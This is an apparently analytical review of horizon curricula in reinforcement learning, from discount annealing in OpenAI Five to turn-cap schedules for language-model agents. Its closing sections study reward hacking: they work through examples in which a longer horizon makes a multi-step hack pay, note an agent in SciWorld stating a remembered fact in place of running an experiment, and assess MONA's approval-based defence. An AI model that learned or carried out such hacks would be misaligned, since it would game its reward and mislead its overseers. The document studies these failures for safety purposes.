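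OpenAI Five kept λ at 0.95 throughout, so the weights on later errors add up to about 20. An action therefore gets direct credit for events over roughly 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds of play, and an error 100 steps later has a weight of less than 1%. Raising the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds barely changes this span, because the sum of the weights grows only from 19.2 to 19.9.

Credit for later rewards has to come through the value function. Suppose a hero moves into a position from which its team destroys a tower three minutes later. The reward arrives 1,350 steps after the move, far too late for the move to get direct credit. The move gets credit only if the value function already assigns a higher value to the new position than to the old one, which it learns to do over many games as value propagates back from later states.

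The way OpenAI divided up the games made this unavoidable. The machines that ran them sent data to the optimizer in segments of 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, so no segment contained both an action and its result several minutes later. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) explains that, within a segment, each update propagated errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds.

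A change in γ therefore affects credit for distant rewards only as fast as the value function learns. Right after an increase from γ to γ′, the prediction error equals the old error plus (γ′ − γ)V(sₜ₊₁). The added term works like a bonus for reaching states with high value under the old value function, and it corresponds to the first correction in the series from Tang and colleagues. This bonus is a sensible starting point if states that are good in the short run are also good in the long run.

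The first correction after raising γ can be too small to change the agent's choice. At the junction described earlier, where turning left is worth 10 points, the first state on the right has a value of 12.8 under an accurate value function at γ = 0.4. If the trainer raises γ to 0.6, turning right is worth 25.92, but the agent computes only 0.6 × 12.8 = 7.68 from its old estimate. It keeps turning left until exploration has taken it into the corridor often enough to raise the estimates there.

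Large value errors can also damage the policy directly. In OpenAI Five, the policy and the value function shared most of one network, and errors in either changed the shared part. This is a good reason to extend the horizon gradually over days, although Berner and colleagues do not report comparing a gradual change with a sudden one.

The OpenAI Five team was equally careful with other changes. When they altered the network's structure, they set the learning rate to zero for several hours so that the optimizer's running averages could settle. When they gave the agent control of a new action, they slowly raised the share of training games that allowed it from 0% to 100%. If TrueSkill fell, they went back and tried again more slowly. The same rule would suit a horizon extension, since a fall in skill may mean that the value function has not yet adjusted to the longer horizon.

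### What happened when training continued at longer horizons

The best evidence that longer horizons helped comes from an experiment by Berner and colleagues. They took an agent trained at a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training copies of it at several horizons, including a control that stayed at 180. They then measured how often each copy beat the original agent. Longer horizons gave higher win rates up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller at the high end.

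Because all the runs started from the same model, the extra skill cannot come from a better start or from additional training alone. The same design can serve as a safety check if the trainer also measures unwanted behavior. The researchers measured only wins against the saved agent, so the result shows that the longer horizon made the agent stronger but not how else it changed the agent's play.

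They also did not compare the schedule with training at a long horizon from the beginning. They started from a skilled agent because they expected long-range planning only in highly skilled agents. That assumption is plausible, but the fork cannot test it. An agent trained at 12 minutes from its first game might have learned more slowly, caught up later or ended up stronger.

In the closest experiment, Berner and colleagues trained an agent from scratch with a one-hour horizon and rewarded it only for winning or losing. It reached a TrueSkill of 155, well above the 100 of a hand-scripted agent, but learned much more slowly than an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and the usual rewards. Learning with such a long horizon from the start was therefore possible, but either the horizon or the lack of intermediate rewards could explain the slower progress.

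The team did compare settings from the start of training for team spirit, which controls how much an agent shares in its teammates' rewards. Runs with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest at the lowest skill levels, and runs at 0.5 were fastest once TrueSkill reached 150. This supports starting with rewards that are easy to trace to one hero's actions. Similar runs with horizons of 60, 180 and 840 seconds could have shown whether it also helps to start with rewards that are close in time.

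Berner and colleagues conclude from the fork that their training could assign credit accurately over 6 to 12 minutes. The agent's own plans may have been much shorter. Raiman and colleagues trained small networks to predict future events, such as the destruction of a tower, from the agent's internal memory. They found evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds before the agent carried them out. In the first game against the world champions, for example, the networks predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it.

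This method is not well suited to finding longer plans, because the predictions used a discount with a two-minute horizon. An accurate prediction might also reflect a good sense of where the game is heading rather than a plan. Still, the researchers found that later versions of the agent allowed earlier predictions. These versions appear to come from Rerun, where predictions about the agent's own objectives were best around version 10,000. The horizon extension began much later, at version 23,000, so it is unlikely to be the main source of these predictions.

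### Divine Rapier and the order of changes

Rerun had a problem that had not appeared in OpenAI Five. The agents trained with all the final heroes and items from the start, including Divine Rapier, a valuable weapon that its owner drops on death and any other player can pick up. As the agents began to use it, their rewards and TrueSkill fell. Berner and colleagues repeated the experiment with the item banned, and TrueSkill continued to improve.

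OpenAI Five had received the same item on November 28, 2018, five months into training and after the trainers had raised team spirit to 1. Rerun began with team spirit at 0.3. Berner and colleagues suggest that transferring such a valuable item made rewards vary more, which kept the agent from learning a reliable value function. With team spirit at 1, the five heroes share every reward equally, so it matters less which of them holds the item.

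The researchers did not test this explanation. Banning the item showed that it caused the decline in Rerun, but to show that the order mattered, they would have had to introduce the item later in the same run or start with team spirit at 1. The two agents also differed in skill, network history and other settings when they first encountered the item.

Extending the horizon makes the agent depend more on its value function to assign credit for distant rewards. If a new item makes the value function unreliable at the same time, the agent becomes more dependent on it when its errors are largest. A trainer can reduce this risk by making one change at a time and waiting for skill to recover before the next. This also makes it easier to find the cause of any drop in performance, which was difficult in a ten-month run with more than twenty major changes.

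### Methods that adjust the discount automatically

In several methods, the system learns a rule for when to raise γ, instead of the trainer deciding. In meta-gradient methods, the agent updates its policy using the current γ, checks how well the updated policy does on further experience, and changes γ in the direction that would have improved the result. Samiei and colleagues point out that such an agent still has only one horizon at a time, so its value function has to adjust whenever γ changes.

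DeepMind's Agent57 avoids this by learning several policies with different discounts and amounts of exploration. A selection algorithm favors the policies that have recently earned the most reward, so the agent can use short horizons early in training and switch to longer ones later if they do better. In 2020, Agent57 became the first agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the Atari test suite.

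Another approach combines several value functions in one agent. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes how Fedus and colleagues did this in 2019 to produce discounts that do not shrink geometrically. If an agent gives equal weight to every γ between 0 and 1, the weight of a reward t steps away is the average of γᵗ, which is 1/(t + 1). This weight, known as hyperbolic discounting, falls quickly at first and then slowly, so a reward 99 steps away still has 1% of its weight. Predicting returns over several horizons may also help the network learn more useful features of each state.

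The main advantage for a horizon curriculum is that each value function keeps its own γ. Lengthening the horizon then means giving more weight to long-horizon estimates that have been trained all along, and no estimate has to grow 14-fold. These estimates are still noisy early in training, but they have little effect on the agent's actions until their weight increases.

Samiei and colleagues tested a version with ten discounts and a small network that learned to weight them in each state. They trained it on three grid tasks in sequence, for 4,000 episodes each. They trained the weighting network to reduce the prediction error of the combined estimate, calculated without discounting. The network usually chose suitable discounts on the first two tasks. On the third, in five of the nine runs they describe, it gave more weight to discounts that did poorly when used alone. Even so, the agent collected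 the large reward in some runs where a conventional agent with the same discount failed. The combination may therefore work for reasons other than finding the right horizon.

*Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) uses a fixed rule instead of a learned one. Its agent gives more weight to short horizons when its estimates for the available actions are close together, and to longer horizons when one action clearly stands out. The estimates tend to separate as the agent learns, so the rule produces a curriculum without a preset schedule. In a task where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the weighted average of the agent's discounts rose from 0.782 to 0.816 during training.

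They also compared it with linear discount annealing, which raised γ from 0.80 to 0.99. All the agents used neural networks, and each result is an average over ten runs of 300 episodes. The table converts their total scores into steps per episode. Fewer steps are better in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and in MountainCar, the hill-climbing task. More steps are better in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole.

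| Task | Fixed γ | Steadily rising γ | Mixed discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 126 | 222 | 116 |
| MountainCar | 198 | 199 | 184 |
| CartPole | 127 | 134 | 135 |

The schedule did much worse than a fixed discount in Acrobot and slightly better in CartPole. In MountainCar, both averages are close to the standard limit of 200 steps, so the agents rarely reached the goal with either method.

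The shape of the schedule may explain the poor result in Acrobot. If γ rose over the whole run, the effective horizon was still below 10 steps halfway through training and reached 20 only after 79% of it. Even the better agents took over 100 steps per episode. Raising the horizon at a steady rate instead would have taken it past 50 steps by the halfway point. The result shows that a badly timed schedule can be worse than no schedule, but it counts against this schedule more than against discount annealing in general.

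*AdaGamma* (2026) trains a network to choose a separate discount for each state. It can be added to PPO and starts from γ = 0.98, with a warm-up of 100,000 steps. The agent could then look far ahead in some states and only a few steps ahead in others. The trainer would have no single horizon extension to phase in, and no obvious time to save the model and compare its behavior before and after.

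## How to lengthen the episodes of language-model agents

Trainers of language-model agents usually lengthen the episode instead of raising the discount factor γ, because many of their methods do not discount rewards. An agent that searches the web or operates an app typically gets one reward at the end of the episode, and the training method credits it to everything the agent did. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists a discount factor of 1.0 in its settings. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) maximizes the expected final reward, undiscounted. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates one advantage for the whole episode and applies it to every token the agent generated. When γ is already 1, annealing cannot raise it further, and the turn cap limits how far ahead a reward can lie.

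Raising the cap therefore has a larger effect here than in the discounted robot-control tasks described earlier. Raising it from 10 turns to 20 lengthens the optimization horizon as well as the episode, because the final reward can reinforce actions up to 19 turns earlier, rather than 9.

### Why long tasks give little to learn from at first

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

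A = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training makes every action in a successful attempt more likely and every action in a failed one less likely.

GRPO has no value function, so an extension leaves no outdated value estimates to relearn, which was a major concern with OpenAI Five. But when every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. The same happens when every attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both outcomes with probability

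1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

In a group of 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 15% when the agent's success rate is 1%, 81% when it is 10%, and almost 100% when it is 50%. An agent that almost never completes the full task therefore wastes most of its attempts, so the trainer needs an easier version of the task. Trainers have made tasks easier by capping the number of turns, using shorter tasks, and starting the agent close to the goal.

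### Raising the turn cap in stages

ScalingInter-RL, a method by Xi and colleagues, trains the agent under a low turn cap for a set number of update steps, raises the cap, and repeats. They scheduled the increases at fractions of the length of an ordinary training run and did not tune the timing.

Xi and colleagues started with a low cap because they had seen reward collapse in Deep Search, an environment in which the agent answers questions using a search engine. With a cap of 10 turns, the agent improved faster at first than with a cap of 5, but its reward then collapsed. With a cap of 5, it learned steadily and leveled off. The staged run started slowly but finished with the highest reward. They attribute the collapse to noisier rewards, difficulty crediting the right actions, and overfitting to accidental behavior.

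They then compared staged and ordinary training in five environments, using Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The last column of the table gives the number of test tasks, calculated from the percentages.

| Environment | Ordinary training | ScalingInter-RL | Extra tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (using websites) | 22.0% | 26.0% | 2 of 50 |
| Deep Search | 34.0% | 38.3% | 17 of 400 |
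| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 89.0% | 91.0% | 2 of 100 |
| BabyAI (moving through a grid world) | 92.2% | 96.7% | 4 of 90 |
| SciWorld (simulated experiments) | 50.5% | 57.0% | 13 of 200 |

None of the five differences is large enough on its own to rule out chance. On TextCraft, Xi and colleagues also report 83% for a 7B model trained with GRPO in another comparison. The gap between their two results for what looks like the same method is larger than the gain from the staged schedule. But all five differences favor the schedule, which is moderate evidence for a small benefit. Xi and colleagues say the schedule greatly reduces computing time, but their results tables give no compute figures, so it is unclear whether it improves scores when compute is equal.

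Tai and colleagues used a similar schedule with much longer episodes. Their agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, answers research questions about images by searching and browsing the web. After training the model to imitate about 27,000 example episodes, they ran reinforcement learning for 25 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. They capped episodes at 25 turns for the first five steps, 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten.

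The agent improved, but other changes coincided with the extensions. For the first five steps, a stronger model guided the agent by scoring its individual tokens, and this guidance ended just as the cap rose to 50. At step 20, after the agent's choices had become too uniform, the researchers went back to a saved model, lowered the learning rate and added a larger bonus for varied choices. The final agent scored 42.3% on BrowseComp-V³, a test of web research with images, with 75 turns per question and 35.7% with 50, so several points of the final validation score came from the longer limit at test time.

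For contrast, Tai and colleagues trained an agent with a cap of 75 from the start. Its scores were at first close to those of an agent capped at 25, and then they fell. But this agent kept receiving token-by-token guidance, and the agent capped at 25 also got worse when the guidance continued past the fifth step. The guidance may therefore have caused both declines. A run with the main recipe and a constant cap of 75 would have separated the effect of the cap from that of the guidance.

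The time saved was probably modest. Collecting the attempts took 14.8 minutes per step under the first cap and 25.3 minutes on average afterward. If the first five steps had also taken 25.3 minutes each, collection over all 25 steps would have taken about 53 minutes (9%) longer. Tai and colleagues have not added up the total sampling, including the steps they abandoned at the rollback, and they did not match compute between runs. The agent made 14.3 tool calls per episode in the first five steps and 21.7 in the last five, far fewer than the cap allowed, so the final cap of 75 affected only unusually long episodes.

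### Setting the cap from successful episodes

A schedule fixed in advance can keep raising the cap after longer episodes have stopped helping. Elastic Horizon, a method by Zhang and colleagues, instead adjusts the cap according to how many turns the agent needs to succeed. It takes the 90th percentile of the lengths of the last 100 successful episodes and adds 10 turns to get a target. After each training step, it moves the cap a tenth of the way toward that target.

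If the cap is 15 turns and the 90th percentile is 12, the target is 22 and the new cap is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 22 = 15.7. If the agent later solves tasks in fewer turns, the target falls and the cap can fall too. The cap stays between 5 and 50 turns and does not change until the agent has at least 20 successes.

The full listing of the algorithm rounds the cap down to a whole number after each step, which could slow the growth considerably. For example, 15.7 would go back to 15. With these settings, the cap would rise from 15 to 16 only if the 90th percentile were 15, meaning that about a tenth of recent successes had used every available turn.

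Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps, and on BFCL, a benchmark for calling software functions over several turns. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters for 200 steps using GRPO and gave unfinished episodes a reward of 0. Their linear schedule, modeled on ScalingInter-RL, raised the cap from 10 to 50 over the whole run. The stepped schedule used caps of 15, 20, 30 and 50 for 50 steps each. The table shows the average success rate over eight attempts per task.

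| Turn cap | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 66.9% | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 60.4% | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| Linear schedule | 36.2% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 70.2% |
| Stepped schedule | 37.3% | 55.8% | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 71.6% | 77.9% | 73.6% |

Elastic Horizon comes first in every column, but with the 7B model it leads the next-best schedule by only 2.2 to 2.5 points, and the standard deviation over three training runs is about 2 to 3 points. Its 10-point lead on AppWorld with the 14B model is much larger, but the researchers had the budget for only one run per method at that size.

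The runs had the same number of steps but used different numbers of tokens. To reach a success rate of 50% on AppWorld, the 7B agent needed 36 million tokens with Elastic Horizon, 50 million with no schedule (a fixed cap of 50), and 74 million with the linear schedule. It never reached 50% with the stepped schedule. These success rates seem to count a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

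The agent trained with Elastic Horizon peaked at 56.9% after 85 million tokens, and the agent with a fixed cap of 50 peaked at 56.5% after 91 million. The fixed-cap agent then got worse and ended training at 49.2%, but saving its best version would have given nearly the same result as Elastic Horizon without a schedule. As with the rising discount in the Atari game Q-bert, the schedule's main benefit was faster learning.

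Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with a range of fixed caps. Success stopped improving at a cap of about 30 turns on AppWorld and about 20 on BFCL, which is a strong reason not to raise a cap indefinitely. But the main comparison doesn't include an agent with a fixed cap of 30, so it doesn't show whether adjusting the cap works better than finding a good one and keeping it.

The final cap alone does not explain the method's success. With a headroom of 10 turns, the final cap averaged 28.1 and the agent solved 39.5% of AppWorld tasks. With a headroom of 15, the final cap was 28.7 but the agent solved only 25.9%. Zhang and colleagues attribute gaps like this to differences between runs, yet the standard deviation they report for the method is only 2.4 points. How the cap changes during training may matter more than its final value, or the method may be less reliable than three runs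 suggest. Zhang and colleagues also chose the headroom that did best on AppWorld but list only one setting for each rival schedule.

### What a low cap teaches

When unfinished episodes score zero, a low cap changes which behavior is best. Suppose a research agent has two habits. If it hurries, it answers after three turns and is right 40% of the time. If it checks its sources, it is right 80% of the time when it finishes, but it finishes within 10 turns in only 30% of episodes and within 20 turns in 90%. Its average reward is then:

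| Turn cap | Hurried answer | Thorough answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

Under a cap of 10, training favors hurried answers even though thorough ones are twice as accurate. If the agent starts by making hurried and thorough attempts equally often, its average reward is 0.32. Hurried attempts score 0.08 above this average and thorough ones 0.08 below it, so every update makes the agent a little more hurried.

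Raising the cap to 20 reverses the advantage, but the agent can discover this only by making thorough attempts. If training under the low cap has reduced thorough attempts to 1%, only 15% of groups of 16 contain at least one. In the rest, the agent compares hurried answers only with each other. If thorough attempts still make up 20% when the cap rises, 97% of groups contain at least one, and the agent can relearn quickly. A trainer should therefore raise the cap before the low cap eliminates the behavior that the longer task needs. Tracking the share of episodes that hit the cap, and how often the agent checks its work, would give some warning.

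Another remedy is to leave unfinished episodes out of the update instead of scoring them zero. In the example, the thorough attempts that finished within 10 turns would then average 0.8 and score higher than the hurried ones. But training would no longer penalize an agent for wandering aimlessly until the cap.

The cap stayed too low in Elastic Horizon when Zhang and colleagues removed the headroom, because the target could then never exceed the length of episodes the agent had already completed. The cap shrank to 6.8 turns, and the agent solved only 15.4% of AppWorld tasks. An agent with five turns of headroom did no better, solving 12.1%.

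Tai and colleagues discouraged hurried answers by subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the agent failed after using fewer than three tools. They did not let rewards fall below zero. As the formula is written, a completely wrong answer scores 0 whether the agent hurried or not, so the penalty affects only answers that earn partial credit. They also subtracted 0.1 for repeated searches.

High caps can have the opposite side effect, because an agent has little reason to stop if extra turns aren't penalized. Xi and colleagues describe trained agents that reached the right web page but then clicked, hovered and scrolled so much that they failed to extract the information. In Long-MDR, failed attempts used more tool calls on average than successful ones at every step the researchers plotted.

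### Building long tasks from short ones

A trainer can avoid rewarding hurried answers by making the task shorter instead of cutting it off. *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) does this by chaining grade-school math problems so that each answer supplies a number for the next problem. In the paper's example, the answer to the first problem is that a babysitter earns $10. In the second, a wallet costs ten times that amount, and the buyer still needs $5 after using savings and gifts. The third asks how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends a 5-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. The model gets a reward only if its final answer is 5 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 1,040.

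The model completes these reasoning tasks in a single response, without tools, so making them longer extends the chain of reasoning rather than the number of turns. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B for 200 steps on single problems, then for 200 steps on chains of two problems, and so on up to chains of five.

Chains of problems are much harder than accuracy on single problems would predict. Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 69% of two-problem chains (0.828²), but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that keeping track of intermediate results is a separate skill, which models do not learn from single problems. Training on single problems alone raised the score on two-problem chains to 39.4%. Adding two-problem chains to the training raised it to 56.2%, and the full curriculum raised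 it to 58.5%.

On longer chains, the full curriculum raised success from 6.7% to 18.8% at length four and from 3.6% to 9.8% at length five. Training on chains of up to four had already raised the length-five score to 9.2%, so almost all of that gain came before the model trained on any chains of five. If all 16 attempts in a group had the same chance of success, an increase from 3.6% to 9.2% would raise the share of groups with both successes and failures from 44% to 79%. The model therefore had much more to learn from in the last stage than it would have had on chains of five at the start, but that stage added only 0.6 points.

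The comparisons are strong evidence that the order of chain lengths matters. Motwani and colleagues trained one model only on chains of five and another on a random mixture of all five lengths. Neither improved on long chains, even though training on the mixture used as much compute as the curriculum. They do not claim that training only on chains of five did too.

This approach needs tasks that a program can join together and check. Math problems suit it well, but a large software project is more than a series of short tasks and may require decisions that no short task involves.

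### Starting near the goal

A reverse curriculum keeps the full task but starts the agent near the end. The trainer takes a successful example, replays most of its actions, and lets the agent finish. Once the agent finishes reliably, the trainer starts it a little earlier in the example. The agent always works toward the real goal, and the remaining task is short because the replayed actions have already completed the earlier part.

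*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second stage. Once the agent can solve most training tasks from their original starting points, it explores from those points along its own paths, and so also learns to handle situations that the examples never reached. Throughout training, the method gives separate credit for reaching a good situation and for finishing the task from it.

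For example, suppose the agent attempts the first few actions four times, reaching situation A three times and situation B once. It then tries to finish four times from each situation, succeeding once from A and three times from B. The estimated values are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, and their average over the four first attempts is (3 × 0.25 + 0.75)/4 = 0.375. The actions leading to B get an advantage of +0.375 and those leading to A get −0.125. The method then compares each attempt to finish only with the others from the same situation. It credits early actions more precisely than GRPO, which gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. It would also credit the first step of a multi-step reward hack more precisely, if that step made high rewards more likely later.

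Du and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The table gives success rates for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. CRPS is an earlier method that also moves the start backward along successful examples, and GiGPO is a variant of GRPO.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| CRPS | 83.0% | 61.0% |
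| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| Reverse-to-forward curriculum | 90.1% | 80.2% |

With the 7B model, the curriculum reached 96.1% and 82.6%, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. These gains are large, but Du and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers. They say they matched the number of interactions with the environment. Their method also used successful examples, which ordinary GRPO does not need. They measured the spread in its scores by testing a single trained model three times, so it reflects variation between tests but not between training runs.

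### When the order helps

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Start, How to Move*, tested more directly which parts of a reverse curriculum matter under GRPO. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on one category of BFCL tasks and always tested them from the true start. Each group of 16 attempts began at the same point in a successful example. The rules for choosing the next starting point were:

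- **Threshold:** move the start earlier after at least 12 successes, later after at most one, and otherwise leave it.
- **Random:** choose any available starting point, regardless of results.
- **Adaptive:** use past results to favor starting points likely to produce both successes and failures.

They also varied whether the agent could take over only between user requests or between individual tool calls. The table lists average success rates for the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, in that order.

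| Training method | Trained category | Untrained categories |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO from the true start | 22.3 / 54.3 / 52.0 | 15.7 / 40.3 / 45.7 |
| Threshold between requests, starting late | 24.3 / 55.0 / 59.0 | 14.8 / 34.7 / 46.1 |
| Threshold between tool calls, starting late | 23.3 / 54.3 / 56.0 | 19.0 / 41.2 / 46.8 |
| Random between tool calls | 29.0 / 56.7 / 56.0 | 19.0 / 36.9 / 45.8 |
| Adaptive between tool calls | 30.0 / 60.0 / 60.7 | 19.8 / 42.7 / 49.7 |

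With the same threshold rule between requests, agents that first started near the end scored 1.3 to 4 points higher on the trained category than agents that first started at the beginning. But with the 4B model, the late-start version scored 5.6 points below GRPO on the untrained categories, so practicing from prepared situations may not always carry over to different tasks.

On the trained category, random starting points did as well as the threshold rule with the 8B model and better with the two smaller ones, so moving steadily backward was not essential. The adaptive rule did best overall, which suggests that it matters most to start the agent where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. This fits with how GRPO learns, which is by comparing the rewards of attempts within a group. Early in training with the 8B model, all attempts failed in 43% of GRPO's groups and 33% of the adaptive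 method's groups. By the end, this had fallen to 23% and 12%.

Replacing uninformative groups did not have the same effect. DAPO, a version of GRPO that collects new attempts when a group's rewards are identical, scored 19.7%, 42.0% and 58.7% on the trained category. It scored lower than GRPO with the two smaller models, although all methods had the same budget of attempts.

The success of random starting points seems to conflict with h1, where a random mixture of chain lengths brought no improvement. The difference may be due to how often the model could complete the full task when training began. In Kim and colleagues' tasks, more than half of the groups that started from the true beginning already contained at least one success, while in h1 the model solved fewer than 4% of the longest chains. A strict order may matter most when the model rarely completes the full task at first, because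 early training on it is largely wasted. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but a trainer can measure the initial success rate before deciding whether a curriculum is worthwhile.

The reverse curricula also saved some computing time, because the agent generated only the last part of each episode. With the 8B model, the threshold rule used 8% less training time than GRPO on BFCL when the agent took over between requests. On AppWorld, where the agent took over between pieces of code, the rule used 21% less training time and raised success from 43.1% to 47.2% on the normal test set. Kim and colleagues matched the number of attempts rather than total compute. They did not repeat any training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

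### No evidence on reward hacking

None of the comparisons above measured reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues report success rates and token use, and Xi and colleagues report rewards and success rates. Kim and colleagues report task completion and training time, and they warn that their results do not show that the agents are safe to use with real accounts. Motwani and colleagues compare the accuracy of final answers, and Du and colleagues compare task scores and success rates.

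Tai and colleagues come closest. They penalized unwanted habits such as repeated searches and checked that scores on a validation benchmark rose along with the training reward. This makes it less likely that the agent only learned to collect bonuses and avoid penalties. But a language model judged the answers during training, and they do not report how often it gave high scores to answers that a person would reject.

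Xi and colleagues suggest that longer episodes help an agent get past shortcuts it learned earlier, but they did not count shortcuts before and after lengthening the episodes. They describe one shortcut that remained after training. In SciWorld, when an experiment ran into difficulty, an agent stated a fact it remembered instead of carrying out the procedure. The environment marked that episode as a failure, but the same shortcut could earn full reward if only the final answer were checked.

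## When a longer horizon makes reward hacking pay

A reward hack can earn less than doing the task as intended under a short horizon but more under a longer one, even if the task and its rewards stay the same. A hack that takes several steps to prepare usually yields its reward late, so a longer horizon can change the best choice, as it did at the junction.

### The crossing point

Consider an invented task in which an agent chooses between two routes. The honest route pays 1 point five steps after the choice and then ends the episode. The hack pays 1 point after 10 steps and another after 14. The honest route is therefore worth γ⁵ and the hack γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁴. Dividing both by γ⁵ shows that the hack is worth more when

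γ⁵ + γ⁹ > 1

which is true once γ exceeds about 0.903.

Suppose a trainer starts at γ = 0.8 and raises it after each epoch by the rule from the 2015 Atari experiment, γₖ₊₁ = 1 − 0.98(1 − γₖ). Training time in the table is in epochs.

| Epoch | γ | Value of honest route | Value of hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.328 | 0.151 |
| 35 | 0.901 | 0.595 | 0.588 |
| 36 | 0.903 | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| 50 | 0.927 | 0.685 | 0.816 |
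| 148 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 1.772 |

An agent that always maximized its discounted return would take the honest route through epoch 35 and the hack from epoch 36 on. Its honest behavior up to epoch 35 doesn't show whether it will stay honest later, because until then the honest route also had the highest discounted return.

A real agent would probably not switch to the hack at epoch 36, because the hack is then worth only 0.001 points (about 0.2%) more, and a learned value function is rarely that accurate. By epoch 50 the advantage is 19%, and at γ = 0.99 the hack is worth almost twice as much (1.77 against 0.95). The agent also has to try the hack before training can reinforce it. If 35 epochs of training have made the hack rare, it may take many more epochs to become common. A test that finds no hacking shortly after the horizon is extended is therefore also weak evidence.

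Keeping the effective horizon shorter than the hack would not have prevented this. At the crossing point the effective horizon is 10.3 steps, but the reward after 14 steps still determines which route has the higher return. Without that reward, the hack would earn the same single point as the honest route but five steps later, so its return would be lower at every γ below 1.

For a hack that yields a single reward, the crossing point depends on the reward's size and delay. If the hack yields twice as much reward as honest work but d steps later, it has the higher discounted return when γᵈ is greater than one half, or equivalently when the half-life is longer than d steps. With a delay of 100 steps, that requires an effective horizon of about 145 steps. If the hack yields ten times as much, an effective horizon of 44 steps is enough. In a real task, the trainer doesn't know the size or delay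 in advance, and the task may allow many hacks with different crossing points.

### The same task with a cutoff

Suppose the trainer uses a hard cutoff instead of a discount, so that rewards more than h steps after the choice don't count, and each step subtracts 0.01 points. With a cutoff below 5 steps, neither route reaches a reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. The honest route is best for cutoffs from 5 to 13 steps, with a value of 0.95, and the hack is best from 14 steps on, with a value of 1.86.

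The step penalty matters when the cutoff is between 10 and 13 steps. The agent then receives one reward on either route, and it prefers the shorter route only because the total penalty is smaller. A penalty above one ninth of a point per step would make the hack not worthwhile at any cutoff, but to set such a penalty, the trainer would have to know how long the hack takes.

With a cutoff of 13 steps, the hack is worth 0.08 points less than the honest route, but with a cutoff of 14 steps it is worth 0.91 points more. Discount annealing spreads the same change over dozens of epochs. A trainer who doubles the cutoff from 10 to 20 steps would skip the point where the hack becomes worth more, without training near it.

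Raising the turn cap creates a similar jump for an agent trained without discounting. No attempt can collect the second reward within 13 turns, but with a cap of 14, an attempt that uses the hack scores almost twice as much as an honest one. Methods that compare attempts within a group would therefore strongly reinforce the hack as soon as it occurred.

### How MONA restricts the horizon

MONA trains with a horizon of one step and puts an overseer's judgment in place of the expected value of later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues have the agent maximize

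rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for action a in state s. The other term, rᴬ, is the approval, meaning the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In the invented task, neither route pays anything on its first step, so the agent would take whichever first step the overseer preferred.

A more general version, M-step myopia, covers the range between MONA and ordinary training. At step i, the agent maximizes the expected value of

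rᴵ(i) + γrᴵ(i+1) + … + γᴹrᴵ(i+M)

plus the approval for step i+M+1. Rewards up to the cutoff count, and the overseer's forecast stands in for the rest. As published, the formula includes the current reward and M later ones. In the paper's experiments, however, M is the total number of steps the agent optimizes over, so that M = 1 is MONA. The horizons below follow the second convention.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards when it chooses an action. It does have an incentive to make the present action look good to the overseer. With longer horizons, rewards beyond an action's cutoff can still affect it indirectly. The action at step 1 gets no credit for such a reward, but the action at step 5 may, and how the agent will act at step 5 affects what the action at step 1 can earn. Farquhar and colleagues call this effect hard to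 predict, though they expect it to be more benign than optimizing the whole episode.

The source of the approval matters as much as the number of steps. In the safest version, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action. In the least safe version, the overseer waits for the episode to end and calculates the approval from the final reward, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. In the paper's experiment on loan applications, a milder version of this brought reward hacking back.

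The paper proves two theorems about approval. If the approval equals an expert's value function, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. If it equals the value function of the best possible policy, the agent learns a best possible policy. "Best" here means earning the most reward as the designer wrote it, so if a hack earns the most, approval computed this way would train the agent to carry out the hack one step at a time.

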